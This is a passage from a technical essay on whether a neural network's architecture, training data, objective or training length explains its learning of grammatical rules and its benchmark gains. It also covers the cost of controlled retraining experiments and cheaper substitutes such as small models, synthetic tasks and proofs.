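Most of the retraining experiments on attention sinks changed one thing at a time. In research on how neural networks learn grammar, several teams since 2020 have retrained models on the same small test while varying the architecture, the data, the length of training and the training objective. After each round, researchers attributed part of the result to a different cause.

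In this research, "hierarchy" means the grammatical structure in which words form phrases, and phrases form larger phrases and clauses. Zhang and colleagues used "hierarchical" in an unrelated sense, to describe stages of processing across layers.

### The question-formation test

English forms a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" Examples like this fit two rules. The structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, while the word-order rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules disagree when the subject contains a clause with an auxiliary of its own:

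| | |
|---|---|
| Statement | My walrus who doesn't sing does move. |
| Structural rule (correct) | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |
| Word-order rule | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

A model typically trains on 100,000 examples. In about half of them it has to form a question, and both rules give the same answer. In the rest it only has to copy a statement. Some of these statements have a clause inside the subject, but the model never sees one of that kind turned into a question.

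The test consists of 10,000 statements on which the rules disagree. The usual score is the percentage of answers that begin with the correct auxiliary. Models nearly always pick one of the two auxiliaries, so 100% means a model follows the structural rule and 0% means it follows the word-order rule.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that could decide between the two rules, yet all learn the structural one. He concluded that they must have an innate bias towards it. Researchers can test what produces such a bias in neural networks by changing one part of the training at a time.

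### Recurrent and tree-shaped networks

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen looked for the source of the bias in the architecture. They trained more than 3,500 models, with 100 runs of each design. Most were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary. An encoder network read the statement, and a decoder network wrote the question.

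They varied the recurrent unit, the part that updates the summary, and the way the decoder looks back at the statement. Location-based attention chooses where to look without checking which words are there, whereas content-based attention checks the words first. The median scores were:

| Recurrent unit | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 78% | 17% |
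| LSTM | 5% | 1% |

Switching from location-based to content-based attention raised the score by 21 points with simple units but lowered it by 61 points with GRUs. The effect of content-based attention depends on the rest of the design, so neither figure is its effect in general.

The seed mattered too: simple networks with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90%.

McCoy and colleagues also traced part of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs to a limit on the values the network stores. A GRU keeps the values in its summary between −1 and 1, but an LSTM's memory has no limit, which may make it easier for the LSTM to count words and so to learn a rule about word order. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing the GRU's limit lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

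The largest contrast was between sequential networks and networks that combine words in the order given by a sentence's parse tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure. A fully tree-shaped network scored 99%, compared with 3% for a similar sequential network. On a second task, choosing between "swim" and "swims", the tree-shaped network scored 94% and no sequential network exceeded 5%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require an architecture with syntactic structure built in.

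However, the tree-shaped network had also received correct parse trees, but the sequential network had not. McCoy and colleagues therefore also trained a sequential network with the parses marked as brackets in the text, and a tree-shaped network with trees that always branched to the right, whatever the sentence.

| | Without correct parses | With correct parses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential network | 1% | 35% |
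| Tree-shaped network | 5% | 99% |

(The paper reports the top-left score as 3% in the main comparison and 1% here.) The tree shape added 4 points without correct parses and 64 points with them. Tree-shaped networks still learned the word-order rule perfectly when the training examples clearly supported it, so the tree shape did not force them to follow the structural rule.

### Pretraining on ordinary text

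All these networks started from random weights and saw only the artificial sentences. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (Mueller, Frank and colleagues, 2022) instead took transformers already trained on large amounts of ordinary text (T5, BART and a multilingual version of each) and fine-tuned them on the same kind of examples. On English questions, these pretrained models averaged between 59% and 99%, while small models trained from scratch scored 7% and 11%.

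The pretrained models were also deeper, with 12 layers rather than one. To separate depth from pretraining, Mueller and colleagues randomised the weights of the large models and trained them on the task for up to 500 epochs (passes through the examples). The best score any of them reached during training was 50%. They concluded that pretraining supplies the bias and that "the architecture does not yield this hierarchical bias by itself".

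This result revised part of McCoy and colleagues' conclusion. T5 has no built-in parse trees, so a model can learn the structural rule without them. But the earlier experiment still shows that built-in trees make a large difference in recurrent networks trained from scratch.

The control with random weights is weaker evidence. Those models did not settle on the word-order rule either, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the models were too large to learn any stable rule from so few examples. A smaller transformer trained from scratch might have done better.

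Another possible objection is that the pretraining text contained the answers. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences for statements next to their matching questions and found 13 such pairs, all of which fitted both rules. But a correctly formed question is evidence for the structural rule even without its statement beside it, and the search could not find questions that appeared without their statements.

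### Depth, width and the kind of text

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which features of the architecture and the text matter during pretraining. To test the architecture, they compared released variants of T5 that each differ from the standard model in exactly one dimension and were all trained on about 34 billion words of web text. They plotted the percentage of completely correct questions against the number of parameters. The slope was 0.70 when the extra parameters came from more layers, 0.25 for wider feed-forward networks and 0.13 for wider token representations. Depth therefore mattered most, which restored some of the credit to architecture.

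They then pretrained their own models on 5 million words of speech to children or on 10 million words of Wikipedia. The scores below are for the correct first auxiliary:

| Model | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 49% | 8% |
| 4 layers | 58% | 35% |
| 8 layers | 73% | 46% |
| 16 layers | 70% | 48% |
| 8 layers, narrower | 62% | 7% |

Simpler text gave better results in every row. With Wikipedia, the standard 8-layer model needed a billion words to exceed 50%. But the comparison was not quite even, because Mueller and Linzen chose the training length that gave the best test results for speech to children, then used the same length for Wikipedia.

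Judging by the table, Mueller and Linzen's conclusion that depth matters more than width may hold for only some kinds of text. With Wikipedia, widening the narrower 8-layer model to the standard width added 39 points, about as much as going from 2 layers to 8. With speech to children, the extra width added only 11 points and the extra depth 24. These differences are uncertain, because they pretrained each model only once. They repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds, but that does not show how much a second pretraining run would differ.

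### Longer training and the objective

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that ordinary transformers can learn the structural rule without pretraining. Earlier teams had stopped training once a model did well on familiar sentence types. Models in the new study averaged below 40% on the test at that point, but at least 80% when trained for 300,000 steps. Some earlier failures that researchers had attributed to the transformer architecture may therefore have come from stopping training too early.

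Depth had a different effect here than in the pretrained models. Murty and colleagues trained models with 2 to 10 layers, with ten seeds per depth, and counted how many runs ever exceeded 80%. Most runs at intermediate depths did, but few of the shallowest and deepest models did.

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, pointed out that the successful study had also used a different training objective. They compared five objectives on transformers, with five seeds each. Three of them matter most for the comparison with earlier work:

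- Language modelling trains the model to predict every word of both the statement and the question.
- Prefix language modelling uses the same network, but only the words of the question count towards the loss.
- Sequence-to-sequence training also counts only the question, and uses a separate encoder and decoder.

Only language modelling gave good results on all the tasks, with an average of about 75% on English questions. The sequence-to-sequence models failed on these questions even when training was extended to 300,000 steps. A GRU also learned the structural rule with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training. The earlier conclusion about recurrent networks therefore depended on the training objective.

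Sequence-to-sequence training changes the architecture as well as the objective, because it uses an encoder and a decoder, which raise the parameter count from 18 to 25 million. Comparing it with language modelling therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Prefix language modelling isolates that effect better, but its results differ less consistently from those of language modelling. With 12 layers, prefix language modelling averaged 60%, and three of the five runs scored 100%. It matched language modelling in some settings on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones.

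Ahuja and colleagues also took a partly trained model that scored 30% and searched for sets of attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set left a smaller network that scored 100%, and switching off another left one that scored 0%, so the model contained both the structural rule and the word-order rule. When they added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the structural rule, they could no longer find a network that followed the word-order rule. The architecture and objective were the same, so the data caused this difference in internal structure.

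They also varied the number of heads. With one head per layer, they found neither of the smaller networks on average, although the full model scored about 70%. This may be a result of the measure rather than an effect of architecture on internal structure, because a six-layer model with one head per layer has only 2⁶ = 64 ways to switch heads off, compared with 2⁴⁸ for a model with eight heads per layer.

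### Which sentences the model copies

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the transformer and the language-modelling objective fixed and changed only the statements that the model copies. They trained 50 models with different seeds on each version of the data. None of the 50 learned the structural rule when no copied statement had a clause inside its subject, but most learned it when all of them did. Language modelling's success in the study by Ahuja and colleagues therefore depended on the copied statements, the half of the training set that doesn't involve forming questions.

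With a mixture of statement types, results varied by seed. Some runs settled at 0% or 100%, while others kept swinging between high and low scores. An average of 75% may therefore describe few of the individual models. The swings also make Murty and colleagues' criterion generous, because a run could meet it by exceeding 80% once, even if it then fell back.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found similar clusters of success and failure in models that learn to add long numbers. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. For outcomes like this, the effect of an architecture is best expressed as a change in the probability of success. If one design succeeds in 30% of runs and another in 70%, and each is run once, there is a 49% chance that only the better design succeeds (0.7 × 0.7), a 42% chance that both succeed or both fail,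 and a 9% chance that only the worse design succeeds. Detecting a difference of this size reliably takes more than 20 runs per design.

### Where the question stands in 2026

Recent work has found a new role for architecture. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Programs that parse sentences often use stacks to track unfinished phrases. The networks had to learn how to use the stack without being given parse trees. All the models had about 200,000 parameters. DuSell and Cotterell searched for a good learning rate and batch size for each design, then ran it five times.

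| Average over five runs | Ordinary transformer | Transformer with the best type of stack |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: whole sentence correct | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Questions: first auxiliary correct | 64.5% | 73.2% |
| Present tense: whole sentence correct | 14.5% | 41.6% |
| Passives: whole sentence correct | 0% | 0% |

The gain in complete questions is large, but the gain in the first auxiliary is well within the variation between runs. The stack may therefore help a model more with carrying out the rest of the transformation than with choosing the right rule. On the tense task, the model with a stack still followed the word-order rule more often than the structural one. No recurrent network with an added stack passed even the test on familiar sentence types.

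Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained models on between 10 and 100 million words of more natural text, much of it transcribed speech, instead of artificial sentences. In their test, the model has to give the correct one of two questions a higher probability, rather than write a question itself, so guessing scores 50%. On question formation, transformers scored 55% after 10 million words and 52% after 100 million. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger of these transformers but was trained on far more text, scored 79%.

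Removing every sentence that directly demonstrated the structural rule made little difference, and accuracy was 56% after training on 10 million words. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored 59–61% on question formation, higher at every size than those trained on the child-oriented mixture, which is the opposite of what Mueller and Linzen found. Yang and colleagues write that the child-oriented text was better for this task, but their accuracies show the reverse. The two studies used different tests, objectives and text, so both results could be right for their own settings.

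Yang and colleagues also tried three ways of building in a bias: training the model on nested brackets before any text, guiding its attention with parse trees, and making it focus on nearby words early in training. These changes improved the model's grammar in general but did not consistently help with question formation or the other difficult constructions in the test. Nobody has yet identified an architecture that reliably learns the structural rule from about as many words as a child hears.

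### Why the credit has no fixed division

McCoy and colleagues' experiments show why it is hard to say how much of a result is due to the architecture. Their tree-shaped network with correct parses scored 98 points more than the sequential network without them. If we change the architecture first and then add the parses, the architecture accounts for 4 points and the parses for 94. If we add the parses first, they account for 34 points and the architecture for 64. Both calculations use the same four scores, and the data give no reason to prefer either order. When causes interact this strongly, a statement such as "architecture explains most of the difference" has no definite meaning.

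An architecture's effect is well defined once the dataset and objective are stated, and it can be estimated by comparing two models that differ only in architecture. If the effect is large, the architecture matters under those conditions, but the effect may vanish or reverse under others. Even if the effect is zero, the architecture might still matter with a different dataset or objective. An ordinary transformer seemed unable to learn the structural rule until researchers trained it for longer with a different objective.

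A conditional claim can still be useful, because a developer who plans to use the same data and objective needs to know only the effect in that setting. The claim should name the setting, for example: "In recurrent networks trained from scratch with a sequence-to-sequence objective to turn statements into questions, a tree-shaped design with correct parses leads to the structural rule, and a sequential design usually does not." It has to include the objective because a sequential GRU did learn the structural rule with language modelling. The later studies refute only the broader idea that learning the structural rule requires a tree-shaped architecture.

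A broader claim about grammar needs further comparisons that use a different objective, much longer training and a different mixture of sentences, because each of these changes has already overturned an earlier conclusion.

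## What controlled retraining costs at large scale

McCoy and colleagues could train more than 3,500 models because each one was tiny. Many claims about architecture concern much larger models, such as Llama-3-70B, which Zhang and colleagues included in their comparison. At that size, a single training run costs millions of dollars.

### Estimating the cost of a run

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

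training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The resulting rule of about six operations per parameter per token leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention, which grows with the length of the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) use the rule in *Olmo Hybrid* to compare released models, counting only the parameters active for each token in mixture-of-experts models.

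*Physics of Language Models* reports a recent cost of roughly $100,000 for training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. The run took about 40,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s, which implies a price of about $2.50 per GPU-hour.

Suppose a researcher wants to test a claim about a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Priced run: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²² operations
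- 70-billion-parameter run: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The larger run needs about 131 times as much compute, so it would take about 5.25 million GPU-hours and cost about $13 million. Two arms with three seeds each would cost about $79 million.

This calculation assumes that cost rises in proportion to compute. Meta has published the GPU-hours for its Llama 3.1 models, which makes a rough check possible:

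| Llama 3.1 model | Estimate for 15 trillion tokens (H200 hours) | Meta's figure (H100 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.6 million | 1.46 million |
| 70B | 5.25 million | 7.0 million |
| 405B | 30.4 million | 30.84 million |

The H100 is older and slower, so Meta's figures should be somewhat higher. The estimate is reasonable for the two larger models but less than half of Meta's figure for the smallest. It could easily be wrong by a third for a 70-billion-parameter model, and a less efficient training setup would cost more.

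### How the total changes

The number of runs, their length and the price of a GPU-hour all affect the total:

| Experiment | Runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, three seeds each | 6 | $79 million |
| One seed per arm | 2 | $26 million |
| Six seeds per arm | 12 | $158 million |
| Three seeds per arm, plus a sham arm | 9 | $118 million |
| Three seeds per arm, under two recipes | 12 | $158 million |
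| Three seeds per arm, at $4.56 per GPU-hour | 6 | $144 million |
| Three seeds per arm, with 1.4 trillion tokens | 6 | $7 million |
| Three seeds per arm, with 7 billion parameters | 6 | $8 million |

Six seeds per arm may be necessary, since three are too few for a permutation test.

An H200 rented for $4.56 an hour on September 7, 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that H200 prices were still rising in late November. Newer chips do not necessarily make a run cheaper. Lambda, the cloud company that published *Open model, open metrics*, hosted about half of a 6-trillion-token run of a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 6.19 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. That is about 76,000 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 105,000 on H200s. But B200s rented for $6.75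 an hour in September, so at that month's prices the work would have cost about $500,000 on either chip.

These totals exclude tuning and failed attempts. *Physics of Language Models* used about 1.2 million GPU-hours for its 64 reported runs and about 1 million more for development. At the same ratio, development would add about $65 million to the $79 million budget.

### Training ablations at StepFun

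Developers run controlled comparisons before committing to a design. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the AI company StepFun, describes two sets of training ablations for a mixture-of-experts model of the same name.

The first set compared four arrangements of attention layers in models with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. Each model trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Full attention covers the whole text, while sliding-window attention here covers only the last 512 tokens and needs much less computation for long texts.

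| Arrangement | Average score after pretraining | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 54.1 | 33.2 |
| Alternating sliding-window and full | 54.6 | 34.1 |
| Three sliding-window layers for each full one | 53.6 | 32.5 |
| The same, with 48 instead of 32 query heads in sliding-window layers | 55.7 | 32.9 |

StepFun chose the last arrangement, which had the best score after pretraining and used far less compute on long texts than full attention. After fine-tuning, however, the alternating arrangement scored higher. StepFun doesn't report repeating the runs with different seeds, so differences of about a point could be noise.

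The second set used models with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, trained on about 250 billion tokens. It compared a model that had a gate on each head's output with one that had a learned "sink token" to absorb spare attention. Similar gates had nearly removed attention sinks at 15 billion parameters. The gated model averaged 64.4 on six benchmarks, and the sink-token model averaged 62.5.

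These runs used less compute than their total parameter counts suggest. Counting only active parameters, the rule of thumb gives about $53,000 for a run in the first set and about $31,000 for one in the second. The true costs were probably higher, because mixture-of-experts models often use hardware less efficiently, but still a tiny fraction of $13 million.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

Ai2, a non-profit research institute that publishes its models' weights, data and code, ran a longer comparison. Its Olmo 3 7B is a transformer that uses sliding-window attention in three quarters of its layers. In Olmo Hybrid 7B, Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with a fixed-size memory. Each model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which would cost about $525,000 per model at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

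Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean". They list these differences:

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the layers | Sliding-window attention | Gated DeltaNet |
| Head size in those layers | 128 | 96 for queries and keys, 192 for values |
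| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Width | 4,096 | 3,840 |
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Learning-rate schedule | Piecewise | Smooth (cosine) decay to 10% of the peak |
| Pretraining data | Mix for Olmo 3 7B | Improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Mid-training data | Mix for Olmo 3 7B | The same mix with light extra filtering |
| Mid-training batch size | Standard | Doubled |
| Position encoding after extension to long texts | Adjusted rotary encoding | None |
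| Post-training data | Standard | Extra examples of tool use |

Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected data after the main pretraining. The team merged two mid-training runs for Olmo Hybrid, as it had for Olmo 3 32B. Olmo Hybrid's pretraining run moved from H100 to B200 chips about halfway through.

The changes in width and number of heads come with the architecture. DeltaNet heads have more parameters, so the team removed two heads per layer to keep the models about equal in size and speed. The changes in data, schedule and batch size are part of the training recipe.

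The data mix is probably the most serious confounder for the pretraining results. *Physics of Language Models* cites Nvidia runs in which the choice among three web corpora changed the average score on ten benchmarks by up to 7 points. The two Olmo mixes may differ much less than those corpora. Merrill and colleagues also started a preliminary run with the older mix and saw similar trends early in training, which is reassuring but does not cover the later stages.

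For long texts, an extra measurement separates two of the changes. On RULER, which tests finding and using information in long texts, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 at a length of 64,000 tokens, and the released Olmo Hybrid, which drops the rotary encoding, scored 85.0. A version of Olmo Hybrid with the same adjusted rotary encoding as Olmo 3 scored 76.9. Olmo Hybrid's 14.1-point lead therefore shrinks to 6.0 points when both models use the same encoding. The other 8.1 points come from dropping the encoding, and nobody has reported whether that would help Olmo 3 too.

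### What the smaller controlled runs added

Ai2 says the gains "appear to be a property of the architecture". The best support is a set of smaller runs in which Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a purely recurrent model and the hybrid with identical data, optimizer settings and evaluation. They trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The largest of these runs would cost about $2,000 at the same price.

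Each run gave results for five amounts of data. The team lowered the learning rate to zero at five points during training, measured the loss, and then continued at the normal rate. To the results for each design, they fitted a scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, while A and B scale the loss added by limited parameters and limited data, respectively. When all five constants could vary, the results were too uncertain to distinguish the designs. With α and β fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2–87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7–102.0). The hybrid therefore seems to need less data to reach the same loss. These intervals may be too narrow because the 35 measurements for each design come from only seven runs.

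For the 7-billion-parameter pair, the fitted laws predict a loss of 2.16 for Olmo 3 and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid, and the actual losses were 2.17 and 2.14. Each prediction was off by about 0.006, roughly a fifth of the gap between the two models. The small runs used the same data mix for both architectures, so the architecture could account for most of that gap. But the transformer's law was off by about 0.03 for the larger Olmo 3 32B, as much as the whole gap, so predictions this far beyond the fitted sizes are not always so accurate.

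The small runs also tested explanations for the benefit. At 1 billion parameters, the average prediction error on a set of benchmark tasks was 0.682 bits per byte for the transformer and 0.669 for the hybrid. A hybrid with Mamba2 layers instead of Gated DeltaNet scored 0.698, worse than the transformer, so adding recurrent layers does not always help. Merrill and colleagues theorize that the hybrid does better because it can track changing information, which depends partly on a setting that allows negative eigenvalues in the memory update. Yet the hybrid without this setting scored 0.667, about the same as with it. They acknowledge that something else may explain the improvement.

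### Comparing the two models token by token

Ai2 released both models, so Li and Merrill could compare their behaviour in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026). They ran both models on the same prose, code and markup and subtracted the hybrid's loss from the transformer's at every token. A positive difference means the hybrid predicted that token better.

In prose, the difference averaged 0.038 nats for content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 for function words, such as "the" and "of". The hybrid's advantage was larger for opening brackets than for closing ones, and it nearly disappeared when the text repeated an earlier sequence.

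Li and Merrill then wrote artificial texts in which 32 to 1,024 tokens separate a clue from the word that depends on it. The hybrid was better at remembering which person had which attribute and at choosing the right pronoun for someone mentioned earlier. The transformer was better at closing an open bracket or tag, at every distance. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help track a changing situation, while attention is enough when the answer is already visible in the text.

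This comparison doesn't control for the differences between the two training recipes. Li and Merrill describe the data mixtures as closely matched, but the hybrid was trained on the improved mix. They also used the final released models, which differ in position encoding, and that difference could affect how well a model copies text or matches brackets.

Three development models with 1 billion parameters provide a better-matched check, since they shared a data mix and training budget. The largest gap in average loss between the transformer and the hybrid was about 0.06 nats. The gap doubled to about 0.12 nats on the types of words where the 7-billion-parameter hybrid had the largest advantage, excluding repeated sequences. In the later checkpoints, the purely recurrent model roughly matched the transformer on average, but only because an advantage elsewhere offset a loss 0.10 to 0.20 nats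 worse at continuing repeated sequences.

Li and Merrill did not trace these behavioural differences to particular layers or heads, so the internal structure behind them is still unknown.

### Why large experiments rarely answer interpretability questions

Developers run large training ablations to choose a design, so they usually measure loss and benchmark scores. For example, StepFun's report gives only benchmark scores for its comparison of gates with sink tokens. Measuring how much each model attends to the first token would take very little extra work and would add to the evidence on attention sinks.

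Large experiments also tend to use one seed per condition. *Physics of Language Models* varied the learning rate instead of repeating seeds because of the cost. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, since it tests whether a result survives both a second run and a change in tuning, but it does not show how much an internal measure varies between otherwise identical runs.

Developers also may not release the variant they reject, since they have little commercial reason to publish a model they do not plan to use. For interpretability, however, the rejected model is as valuable as the chosen one, because a controlled comparison requires both.

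Releasing the models from both arms lets other researchers make measurements that the developer never considered, including ones not yet invented. Li and Merrill's main analysis took about 100 GPU-hours, while training each of the two models took roughly 200,000 by the rule of thumb. With intermediate checkpoints, researchers could also see when a structure appears in each arm.

*Physics of Language Models* already provides such a release, with 16 transformers of up to 8 billion parameters in eight matched pairs. One model in each pair has Canon layers, which pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. Researchers could test whether these models develop fewer attention heads that look at the previous token, since Canon layers might make those heads unnecessary. If all eight pairs differed in the same direction, chance would be an unlikely explanation. However, the models with Canon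 layers also apply rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so any difference could not be attributed to Canon layers alone. The same project did not release the weights of its 48 linear models, so others would have to retrain them to examine their internal structure.

### What the cost does and does not excuse

A researcher who cannot spend $79 million may reasonably say that the experiment is too expensive. But the expense does not strengthen the remaining evidence, so it gives others no reason to accept the claim without the experiment.

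The cost of retraining does not justify accepting that architecture caused a difference between two 70-billion-parameter models. Testing the competing explanation, that the training data caused it, also requires retraining at that size, so cost would be an equally good reason to accept either explanation.

Researchers can still draw conclusions about the largest models under this standard, which limits only how they word them. They can report that a structure differs between two model families, propose architecture as the cause, and state that nobody has tested this at that size. A developer may also adopt a design on incomplete evidence, because it has to choose something and waiting has drawbacks, but it doesn't need to describe the causal claim as established.

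Training six 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each would cost about $525,000, while training six 1-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens each would cost about $12,000. A researcher who can afford only the smaller experiment can still establish a claim about models of that size, but has to argue separately that it applies to larger ones.

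## Cheaper evidence: small models, synthetic tasks, converted models and proofs

A researcher who cannot retrain a 70-billion-parameter model can choose among four cheaper kinds of evidence. None of them comes from testing the model that the claim is about, so each requires an assumption to apply to that model. The costs below assume $2.50 per GPU-hour.

| Evidence | Rough cost | What it can establish | Assumption needed for large models |
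|---|---|---|---|
| Small models trained on ordinary text | Under a dollar to a few thousand dollars per run | The effect of a design at that size | The effect does not vanish or reverse as models grow |
| Small models trained on synthetic tasks | About $1 to $320 per run | Which designs learn a particular skill, and how | Large models need the same skill, and their data teach it |
| Converted models | Under $100 to several thousand dollars for 8 billion parameters | What a change of design does to a model that is already trained | Training from scratch with the new design would lead to a similar model |
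| Proofs | No computing | What no model of a given design can do | The proof describes real models, and its limit matters at realistic sizes |

### Noise at 1.3 billion parameters

Parts 4.1 and 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, compare similar designs at very different scales. Both cover transformers and three kinds of linear model, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory so that the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. Gated linear attention (GLA) gradually erases old memory as it adds new information. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in Olmo Hybrid, compares each new item with what is already in memory and stores only the correction. Mamba2 is a state-space model.

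In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, a common scale in academic research. Changing the random seed moved scores by up to 4 points on Lambada, 3 points on a set of yes/no questions and 9 points on a test of retrieving facts from documents. Scores varied about as much when the seed changed only the starting weights and not the order of the data. The typical difference between architectures is only 1 to 2 points, according to a summary of the series.

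A few differences were large enough to see anyway. For example, the linear models were worse than transformers at retrieving information from a text. But most comparisons were inconclusive, and every model did no better than guessing on a question that required combining two stated facts, so that question could not be used to rank them.

### Canon layers and five synthetic tasks

Allen-Zhu's alternative was to train models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill:

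- Reasoning depth: the model reads the links of a cycle in random order and names the item k steps after a given one.
- Reasoning breadth: the model reads a network of dependencies and lists everything that a given item depends on, in a valid order.
- Knowledge capacity: the model memorises invented biographies, and the score is the number of bits it stores per parameter.
- Knowledge manipulation: the model does arithmetic with remainders after division by 23, without writing down intermediate steps.
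- Language structure: the model learns sequences generated by an artificial grammar.

These tasks provide unlimited examples of graded difficulty, so even small models partly learn the skills. One run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, while training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000.

The tasks led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers. A transformer normally moves information between tokens only through attention, even when a token needs something from its immediate neighbour. A Canon layer adds a weighted sum of the current token's representation and the three before it:

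new h(t) = h(t) + w0·h(t) + w1·h(t−1) + w2·h(t−2) + w3·h(t−3)

Here h(t) is the representation of token t, and each w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the representation. A transformer layer can include this addition at four points: before attention, within attention, before the feed-forward network and within the feed-forward network. Using all four increases the parameter count by only 0.07–0.15%.

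An induction head shows why this could help. To continue "A B … A" with B, the model has to record at B that the preceding token was A. Ordinary transformers use an attention head for this step, but a Canon layer can do it directly.

On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers at least doubled transformers' reasoning depth and raised GLA's from one step to four. With Canon layers in every design, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers, but transformers followed chains two to four times as long. The linear models had far more memory than the chains required, so Allen-Zhu attributes their weakness to errors in storing and retrieving information, which build up with each step.

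The choice of tasks affects the ranking of designs, and researchers disagree about which tasks to use. Allen-Zhu excludes simple recall and copying as too shallow to test an architecture. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) include both among the 16 synthetic tasks they use to compare 24 architectures. They also warn that success on one task does not establish the broader ability the task is meant to test, which is a good reason to use several versions of each task.

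### Testing the predictions in 64 larger runs

Part 4.2 tested the synthetic results with 64 runs, training models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. It used improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet, gave the three linear designs equal memory, and divided their parameters the same way.

| Prediction from the synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Up to 8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
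|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in all eight matched pairs |
| With Canon layers, transformers handle long texts better if rotary encoding covers only part of each head | Held | Held, but only for the two changes combined |
| Among linear models, Canon layers help GLA most and Mamba2 least | Not visible | Held for training loss, but not for every benchmark |
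| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Within the noise | Held on the average of 13 benchmarks |
| Linear models retrieve information less reliably | Visible but less convincing | Held |
| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | All models guessed | Nearly all models guessed |

The linear models retrieved facts less accurately than transformers even in short texts. *Physics of Language Models* describes a test in which a model reads five people's birth years among 500 unrelated tokens and then has to recall one of them. Transformers answered correctly at least 99.5% of the time, while the linear models scored between 72.5% and 98.2%.

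The prediction about multi-step reasoning remains untested at this scale. On a two-step question with three possible answers, the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model stayed near the 33% expected from guessing.

Some results had no counterpart in the published synthetic experiments. At 8 billion parameters, a transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. A more lightweight output gate improved GLA and Gated DeltaNet, although Allen-Zhu does not report the runs that compared it with the original gate.

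The comparison of GLA and Gated DeltaNet shows how easy it is to name the wrong cause. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet led at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. With Canon layers in both designs, the gap shrank to at most 0.3 points, although Gated DeltaNet still led by about one point on MMLU at the two larger sizes. Much of the original lead therefore probably came from mixing information between neighbouring tokens rather than from Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate memory, the obvious explanation.

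The eight transformer pairs cover four combinations of size and training length, each at two learning rates, because Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of the seed. If the pairs were independent, the probability of all eight differences having the same sign by chance would be 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. But pairs that share a seed and data order are not fully independent, and counting only the four combinations gives 2/2⁴, or 12.5%. The margins are more persuasive, because in every combination the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them, by 0.6 to 1.3 points.

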